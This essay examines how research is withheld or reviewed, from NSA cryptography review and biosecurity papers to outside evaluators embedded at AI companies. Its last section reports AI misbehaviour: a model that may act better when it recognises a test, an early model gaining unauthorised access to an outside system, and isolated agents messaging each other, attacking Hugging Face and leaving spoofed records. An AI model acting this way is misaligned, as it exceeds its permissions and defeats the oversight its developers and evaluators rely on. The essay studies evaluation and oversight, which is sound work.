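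Companies sometimes publish embarrassing results, as OpenAI did when it reported that its model had done poor work on safety research without disclosing it. This shows that concern for reputation doesn't always prevent publication, but not how often it does, because readers never see the papers that companies withhold.

### Records that could settle the question

An outsider would need a record of a company's publication decisions to tell whether it is hoarding safety research or lacks the time to publish it. For each piece of research, the record should show when the researchers finished the work, when they submitted it, who reviewed it, what changes the reviewers asked for, and whether they objected on grounds of danger, commercial value or reputation. It should also note whether the company was already using the technique.

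Suppose a company completes 100 safety studies in a year and publishes 40. Readers can learn almost nothing about its motives from those two numbers. Lack of time is a plausible explanation if the researchers never submitted 50 of the other 60, but not if they wrote up and submitted all 60 and reviewers turned them down.

An auditor could then compare approval rates for papers that make the company's models look good and papers that make them look bad. If reviewers approved 18 of 20 of the first kind but only 8 of 20 of the second, the obvious explanation would be that they were protecting the company's reputation. The auditor would first have to rule out danger as the reason, since papers about a model's faults are more likely to contain working attacks. To do that, the auditor could compare papers of similar danger, or check whether reviewers let authors remove the attack and publish the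 rest.

Other signs would be stronger evidence that the stated reason for withholding research isn't the real one. A company can't easily call a technique too preliminary to publish if it has already built it into a product. If reviewers cite danger, they should be able to name what would have to change before publication. If they still object after the developers have fixed the flaw, their objection was probably about something else.

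Even a complete record would miss any papers that researchers never wrote or submitted because they expected a refusal. Their absence could look like a lack of time, so the auditor would also have to interview staff. The essay suggests that outside auditors could see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify whether it shares enough. A company could also publish the totals itself, including the number of papers submitted, changed, delayed and refused for each reason, without revealing any findings.

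### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1975 to 1982

Officials and academics once tried a voluntary system of publication review for cryptography, the science of making codes, and it did produce such totals. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s few people outside it studied the subject. When university researchers took it up, the agency feared that their papers would give foreign governments codes it couldn't break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used.

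The NSA's first attempts to control cryptography research went badly. According to Pierce (1984), *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, the agency tried in 1975 to stop all NSF grants for such research by claiming that only it had the authority to fund it. NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, giving only his home address, to warn that papers at a coming conference might break arms export law. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

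In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. It lifted the order within months, after a public outcry.

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find something better. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they had to accept the need for some restraint as a working assumption.

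Under a system recommended in 1981, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore the whole process.

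Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge of real code systems, and feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. An NSF advisory committee also opposed the plan, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose of supporting basic research, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

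By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found security problems in only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they were resolved. The agency clearly didn't use the system to stop academic cryptography. But authors took part voluntarily, so someone with a very damaging result could have kept it from the agency. The NSA worried about this and called such a result a "blockbuster". It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, presumably because an objection does little good once referees have copies.

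Two years later, Pierce judged that the voluntary system had failed and proposed a law to allow limited review. By contrast, the National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1982 that pursuing security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually leave the country less secure, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as they did, and few papers caused it any difficulty.

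### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

During 2026, the US government became more involved in what AI companies release. In June it asked OpenAI to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. By the end of the year, officials were also discussing with companies which mathematical discoveries the companies should disclose.

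In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses are separate from the attacks on other codes that Anthropic had already published.

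The NSA had gone public three days earlier, urging an immediate move to the new standards and citing "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Outsiders could not calculate the risk because nobody had told them which systems were weak or how weak they were.

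The New York Times then reported that the NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the request was some weeks old, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December.

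VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. According to VandeHei, the companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had not broken the internet's encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and officials feared that China might steal the work. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted by Lotz, 2026, in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). That response leaves open whether the agency had asked for a pause in this one field.

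The 1981 system was weak, but authors and the public could learn far more about how it worked.

| | Study group's system, 1981 | Cryptography findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA received | Finished manuscripts | Companies' private reports of weaknesses |
| What it could ask for | Changes, cuts or a delay | Reportedly, a pause in the research itself |
| Appeal | A committee of five | None that anyone has made public |
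| Public record | About 46 papers, two with problems | No count of findings or requests |

Some of the conditions Wallerstein thought necessary still hold, since the NSA remains expert in the subject and only a few companies have such strong models. But the companies found these weaknesses within months, and more capable models may find others faster than any committee can consider them. VandeHei says the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and has occasionally slowed them. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

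The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but objects to slowing the search for them. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people should trust a code because it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that an absence of known attacks may only mean nobody has tried hard enough. She supports careful disclosure when users need time to replace a weak system. But she doubts that a few companies or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks a pause might leave defenders ignorant of something an adversary finds anyway. She has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

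Two of the companies found weaknesses separately, which gives her some support. If an adversary is likely to find the same weaknesses in two years, finding them now gives defenders a two-year start. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. If a company develops a working attack, a spy could steal it, perhaps long before the adversary would have discovered it. As the recorder at OpenAI showed, someone may get close to a company's private discussions without touching its most protected computers. Moving to new standards also can't protect messages that adversaries have already intercepted, and the NSA has warned that some are storing such messages in the hope of decrypting them later. A pause therefore makes most sense if American companies are far ahead of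 everyone else and bad at keeping secrets, and much less sense if others are close behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their statement and have largely followed her distinction. They still defend the research but withhold their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. But they are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. If these safeguards can't distinguish an attacker from a university cryptographer, they will slow the open research Goldwasser wants to protect, while the companies' own researchers continue in private.

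## Journal review when data, code or methods are withheld

A company may approve a paper for submission but withhold the data, code or methods behind it. The journal's editor then has to decide how much referees can judge without them, and whether to publish a paper that readers can't fully check. Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did, in papers about dangerous germs and toxins.

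### What referees can check

Suppose a company submits a paper reporting that a model found 87.3 per cent of 40 breast cancers in X-rays. A referee can tell from the text alone that this is a mistake, because 35 out of 40 would be 87.5 per cent and 34 would be 85 per cent. The referee can also judge whether 40 cancers are enough to support the conclusions, and whether the comparison with human doctors was fair.

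Other checks need material from the authors. If they supply the model's answer for every X-ray along with the correct diagnosis, the referee can recalculate the results and see whether the model does worse for some groups of women. To check whether the same women's X-rays were also in the training data, the kind of overlap OpenAI found with GPT-4, the referee also needs a record of what the model trained on. The referee usually needs the code to find a programming mistake, and needs the model itself to find out whether it works at another hospital.

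Referees seldom do all this even when they have the material, so much of the checking happens after publication, when other scientists try to use the work. An editor who gets the missing code to the referees therefore solves only part of the problem.

The newest of editors' four main options is tiered access, which means publishing a paper openly but giving its sensitive data or code only to approved applicants.

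| Editor's choice | Who can check the missing material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the paper | Nobody, unless the authors give in | The authors may release it themselves, with no referees at all |
| Show the material to referees only | Two or three people, for a few weeks | Readers have to trust the referees |
| Publish with parts removed | At most the referees and people the authors choose | Other scientists can't repeat the work |
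| Publish with tiered access | Anyone the gatekeeper approves | The gatekeeper may turn away critics, or run out of money |

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*.

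The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the main findings but remove the methods and any details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider cuts, but they wanted the government to set up a system for giving the full papers to scientists with a good reason to see them.

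Nobody found a workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. Those scientists included staff at flu laboratories in many countries, and any of the many recipients could have leaked the details. Officials also had to work out who would choose the recipients, and how to comply with freedom of information laws and with export controls on unpublished technical information. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing them with cuts.

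The advisory board reconsidered in March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing more from the researchers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The journals' referees had read the complete manuscripts, so the proposed cuts would mainly have affected other readers, such as flu laboratories that wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. The delay also made the public debate worse. For months people argued about the experiments using talks and press reports, and many believed that Fouchier's virus had killed ferrets that caught it through the air. His published paper reported that none of those ferrets had died.

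### The botulinum toxin that seemed to have no treatment

In the bird flu case, the plan to withhold details collapsed, but a year later another journal published a paper with a crucial part missing. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, described bacteria from a baby with botulism in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The bacteria appeared to make a new type of botulinum toxin, which Barash and Arnon called type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and scientists classify them by which antitoxin neutralises them. Existing antitoxins seemed to work poorly against type H, so the two researchers withheld its gene sequence until someone had developed a treatment.

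Without the sequence, readers couldn't do the obvious check of comparing the gene with those of known toxins. Once the sequence was public, it showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. In 2015 government scientists reported that the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised the hybrid.

The researchers kept the sequence secret because no treatment seemed to exist, but the secrecy probably slowed the discovery that one did. A specialist who saw how closely part of the toxin resembled type A would have had good reason to test the type A antitoxin again. Withholding the sequence was still defensible in 2013, since publishing it could have been disastrous if the toxin was untreatable. The mistake was having no formal system through which other laboratories could apply to see the sequence and question the result.

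### Google's breast-screening paper

Journal disputes over AI papers have more often involved patient privacy and commercial interests. In January 2020 *Nature* published a study by Google researchers and others of an AI system that looked for breast cancer in X-rays and outperformed radiologists in some settings. The researchers did not release the training code, which they said relied heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They had used two large sets of patients' X-rays under licence.

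Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody could reproduce the study from its published description. The system combined three models, and they listed the basic settings needed to train each one, such as how fast it learned and how long it trained. The published description omitted eight of the 16 settings that applied and was unclear about another. It also left out how the researchers had randomly altered the training images, a common technique that can considerably change a model's performance.

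The objectors complained that Google had made errors too hard to find, which in their view turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology". They had not found an error in the results. They suggested several ways to release more without exposing patients. Google could have published the code, even if it ran only on Google's computers, along with small artificial examples showing how to use it. It could also have released the model's predictions and the correct diagnoses. If the X-rays had to stay private, a few highly trained independent investigators could at least have examined them and verified the analysis.

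In their reply, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) wrote that releasing medical data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients. This is a good reason to protect the X-rays but a poor one to withhold the code, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already warned against using privacy as a reason not to release it. In response to the objection, *Nature* also published an addendum, nine months after the paper appeared, in which the Google team gave some of the missing details of its methods but not the training code.

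Other researchers tried to make such systems easier to compare. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) describes a shared collection of breast-screening models with software that sets up each model, runs it on a chosen dataset and calculates the usual measures of accuracy. A hospital can use it to test models on its own X-rays, which is valuable because the most popular public image sets are small and outdated. But the collection can include only models that developers are willing to share.

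### AlphaFold 3

*Nature* faced a similar dispute on 8 May 2024, when it published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form when they join with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, but this time it offered only pseudocode (an outline of the program, which a computer can't run) and a website where people could request a few predictions a day.

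Roland Dunbrack, a referee for the AlphaFold 3 paper, repeatedly asked for the code during the review but never received it. He then joined nine other scientists in writing an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), which said that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

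The website was a poor substitute for the code, partly because it allowed each user only ten predictions a day. At that rate, a test on 1,000 structures would take 100 days. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) called the complaint ridiculous, since a dozen students with accounts could run 7,000 predictions a month (assuming 20 a day each). But the website also accepted only certain small molecules, however many accounts people used. Wankowicz and colleagues pointed out that nobody could try the model on new drug-like molecules, although the paper presented its ability to handle them as one of its main advances.

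*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code after considering factors such as biosecurity. In those cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which the referees see. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. DeepMind had said the AlphaFold3 website balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to look for drugs.

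Biosecurity would also have been a weak reason for refusing Dunbrack access to the program, because the journal could have asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement or to run it on DeepMind's computers. Either condition would have protected DeepMind's commercial interests fairly well too.

DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024) told other software users that day, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Only academics could get the weights, and they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. AlphaFold 3 therefore had a simple form of tiered access, although DeepMind was both the author and the gatekeeper.

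By then, several groups, including the Chinese company Baidu and the startup Chai Discovery, had built similar models from the published description. This suggests that the pseudocode was more useful than the critics feared, though they were right that rebuilding the model would take months. Rebuilding also can't settle whether the original results were correct, because if the new model does worse, the paper may have left out something important or the people rebuilding it may have made a mistake. Retraction Watch's readers had the same argument about AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program whose code the company never released. One called an independent remake clearly weaker, and another replied that it had since overtaken the original.

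*Nature*'s defenders argued that science gains more from a restricted paper than from no paper. The critics mostly accepted that DeepMind could withhold its code, but they objected to a leading journal endorsing the work anyway. ASBMB suggested that a preprint or a blog post would have been enough until the code was ready. The critics have the better case, because soon after they protested, DeepMind promised to release the code. *Nature* might have got the same promise before publication by making it a condition of acceptance.

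### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made nearly the opposite choice about what to withhold. It let anyone download the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 but kept the training data private. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025. R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from one website alone, so outsiders had tested it far more thoroughly than a few referees could.

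The referees mainly made the company explain itself. In response to their comments, the authors toned down language that made the model sound like a person and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data they had used and the model's safety. The supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on.

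Referees also raised OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from them, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text. Without the training data, the referees couldn't confirm this. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without copying. Those attempts are good evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, since a company with a sound method can still copy.

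An AI governance researcher was less impressed by the review, complaining in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the training data remained opaque and the safety tests were limited. The researcher recommends that journals require standard documentation of data and independent audits. An auditor could have done more than the referees to settle the question about OpenAI's answers by searching the training data without publishing it.

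*Nature* released the exchanges between the referees and DeepSeek along with the R1 paper, which is an easy and useful practice when material is missing. Readers can see that the referees asked about copying and that DeepSeek answered without supplying the data. If the AlphaFold 3 paper had come with a similar file, readers could have learned about Dunbrack's requests without an open letter.

### Microsoft's tiered access scheme

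The most complete attempt to publish a paper while restricting its dangerous parts appeared in *Science* in October 2025. DNA manufacturers use software to check orders, so that nobody can buy the genetic instructions for a dangerous protein. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that this software could miss some proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked on fixes in secret for ten months with manufacturers and biosecurity organisations, and published only after the improved software was in wide use.

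Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the first fixes took a week or two and the first draft of the paper about a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build better defences, while others thought nobody should ever share such information.

The team first submitted a manuscript that left out some sensitive details and explained why. The referees asked for some of those details, so the team designed a system that would let other scientists apply for them, and *Science* accepted it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that, to the company's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information before.

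To decide what to restrict, the authors asked whether publishing each item would make harm easier than it already was. Someone with enough skill could produce some of the material using free tools, so hiding it would have achieved little. This test let them put back much of what they had left out of an earlier version of the paper, posted in December 2024. They sorted the remaining sensitive material into three tiers, in increasing order of risk:

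- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught
- the code for reproducing the whole study.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the scheme. Applicants tell it who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material before they receive it. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the podcast that most applicants should succeed if they have a recognisable employer, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. Rejected applicants get a list of reasons, which they can challenge.

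Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme permanently. To use invented figures, if running the committee and storing the data cost $100,000 a year, a fund earning 4 per cent a year above inflation would need $2.5 million to cover those costs indefinitely. Once IBBIS has the money, Microsoft can't threaten to stop paying if it dislikes a decision, as the Pentagon did with JASON. The scheme also includes a way to lift restrictions when the risk has fallen, and a plan for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

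This solves several problems that officials could not solve in 2012. Applicants know where to apply, the committee has funding, and a scientist with a good reason can eventually repeat the whole study. It was also an easier case, because fairly few people build DNA screening software, while the bird flu papers would have interested laboratories all over the world. The manufacturers also already had their fixes, so fewer people urgently needed the details.

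The scheme's main weakness as a scientific check is that IBBIS is not fully independent of the paper. Alexanian is a co-author, so her organisation decides who may look for mistakes in her work. The right to see reasons for a rejection helps, but an appeal to someone unconnected to the authors would be better. Under the confidentiality agreement, a scientist who finds an error in the code may be able to announce it but not show the lines that prove it. Readers would then have to choose between two experts whose claims they can't check.

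Approved users also receive copies, and IBBIS can't take a copy back. A secure enclave would let users run the code without taking a copy, but it would make building new screening tools harder. The three tiers make the copies less of a problem, because someone who needs only the sequences doesn't have to receive the code.

Deciding when to lift restrictions may also be difficult, because gatekeepers have the same reason to be cautious as a company's publication reviewers. The botulinum case suggests reviewing restrictions on fixed dates and asking outside specialists whether the original danger was real. In this field the reviews should probably be frequent. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, another co-author, said in the podcast that the AI tools used in the study were already two years old and that he would like someone to repeat the study every six months.

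When the paper came out, Alexanian described the scheme as a pilot and said other groups with hazardous findings were already discussing similar arrangements with IBBIS. Its success would be better measured by how many of the people it approves publish a replication or a correction, and how long they waited for access, than by the number approved.

Biosecurity specialists have since proposed tiers for AI tools as well as for papers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends basing access controls on a tool's risk and the kind of access a user would get. For example, users could send requests over the internet to a model that stays on its owner's computers. NTI argues that this can let more people use a tool safely, provided someone oversees how they use it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*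 (2026) compares the framework with an article in *Science* about governing biological data and treats the two as complementary.

These proposals are for developers and governments, but a journal could apply the same idea to its referees. During the review of AlphaFold 3, an account with no daily limit and no restrictions on molecules would have let Dunbrack test the paper's central claims while DeepMind kept the code. He still couldn't have looked for programming mistakes, but he could have found out whether the model worked on molecules its makers hadn't chosen.

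## Letting outside evaluators inside the company

Journal referees see only the work that a company submits, and companies rarely submit the evidence behind a claim that a model is safe to use. Outside evaluators, organisations that test a model or criticise its developer's evidence, are the closest equivalent to referees for such claims. In 2025 these evaluators mostly read documents and sent questions. By the end of 2026 a few had become embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with almost as much access as an employee.

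METR's work shows the change most clearly. METR once played down its role, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it had not intended "to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. METR has since gained more information and more freedom to publish, though not steadily.

### METR's reviews, 2025 to 2026

| Review | What METR saw | What it asked | What it found | Who could veto or redact |
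|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal critique and sample test data | Whether a list of assumptions held, with follow-up questions on five subjects | The risk was very low, but some arguments were overconfident | Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | Whether Anthropic's tests would catch subtle misbehaviour | The risk was very low, but several supporting claims were weak | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR's summary gives no terms for the review |
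| Section on automated research, May 2026 | The section and some non-public material | Whether a staff survey supported the conclusion | The evidence was inadequate, though METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds | METR's summary gives no terms |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, May 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored them | Whether AI agents could start running without permission | They plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make this highly robust | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information or quit silently |
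| Employee-like access at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools, and conversations with staff | How Anthropic handles risks and incidents | No findings yet when Anthropic announced the access | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories |

In the 2025 pilot, METR criticised Anthropic's argument without building its own case. It first asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, because if one is false, a test can mislead even a careful outsider. For example, it asked whether any training would have quietly reduced a dangerous ability, and whether METR was seeing the model's full reasoning or an edited version. METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

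The questions improved Anthropic's report before the public saw it, most notably by exposing the mistake about training pressure on the model's written reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would pursue harmful aims without ever writing about them.

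METR raised a similar doubt in the March 2026 review. Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

That reassurance now looks a little weaker. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts of its security tests for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own earlier search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set included a case from January in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. METR's remark in March was about public use, so the discovery doesn't contradict it, but it does show that serious incidents could go unnoticed for months. Anthropic then searched about 481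 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. As in the weapons laboratories, much of the benefit came while people were preparing for the review.

In May 2026 METR went further and said that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A small sample can miss substantial disagreement. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said a model couldn't do their job, as many as 18 per cent of all staff could still disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05.

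METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes Anthropic's planned corrections into account and still concludes that the section's support is inadequate.

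METR was willing to publish criticism that Anthropic would not have welcomed. But in all three reviews of Anthropic's reports it agreed that the risk was very low, so the reviews don't show what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use. Under some of its agreements, the developer could have suppressed such a finding. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. METR had agreed to do that review before Anthropic announced more generous terms, and published it five days after the announcement.

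For the four-company report, METR removed the companies' veto over publication. It collected evidence between 16 February and 16 March 2026, wrote a private report for each company and asked each to approve the release of its non-public information. It then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, only as notice.

However, any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the release of its information. If, hypothetically, six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies without knowing that it covered only the better ones. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented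 that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to what its own risk assessors have. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. However, METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

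Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. This may matter more than the laptops, because in casual conversation at the office, staff can mention problems that a reviewer working from documents might not know to ask about.

### Checking what a company says

When METR published the 2025 pilot, it warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A developer could mislead reviewers without lying, by sharing a reassuring test and omitting a worrying one, or by giving a questionnaire to someone who didn't know the answer.

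As one check on Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system. By the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, who said nothing that substantially conflicted with the answers. Suppose that a tenth of the relevant staff knew an answer was false and would say so. One interview would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, while 20 would have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). These figures assume that METR picks people at random, but volunteers may well be more loyal or more discontented than their colleagues.

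Some claims are hard to check even when staff cooperate. Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, adjusted for better methods. METR considered the estimate important to its conclusions but could not verify it directly. To do that, reviewers would need the training records, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

Nearly a year later, METR (2026) still relied mostly on evidence from the developer when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic supplied scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and METR added a small number of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then signed off. This was a quick preliminary assessment and needn't meet the standard of a full investigation, but a reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation"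 might imagine something more thorough.

Evaluators can make better checks on site. In summer 2026 METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An honest company can therefore hand over a false record without knowing it, so evaluators need to be able to compare records from different systems.

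OpenAI's embedded programme, announced in November 2026, gives outsiders less freedom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* instead describes agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which gets what its assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise.

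The assessments are still substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining whether the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within it.

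The most unusual restriction is that Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a misunderstanding or a mistaken engineer, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems fair, because evaluators with limited access may never learn of the records they should have requested.

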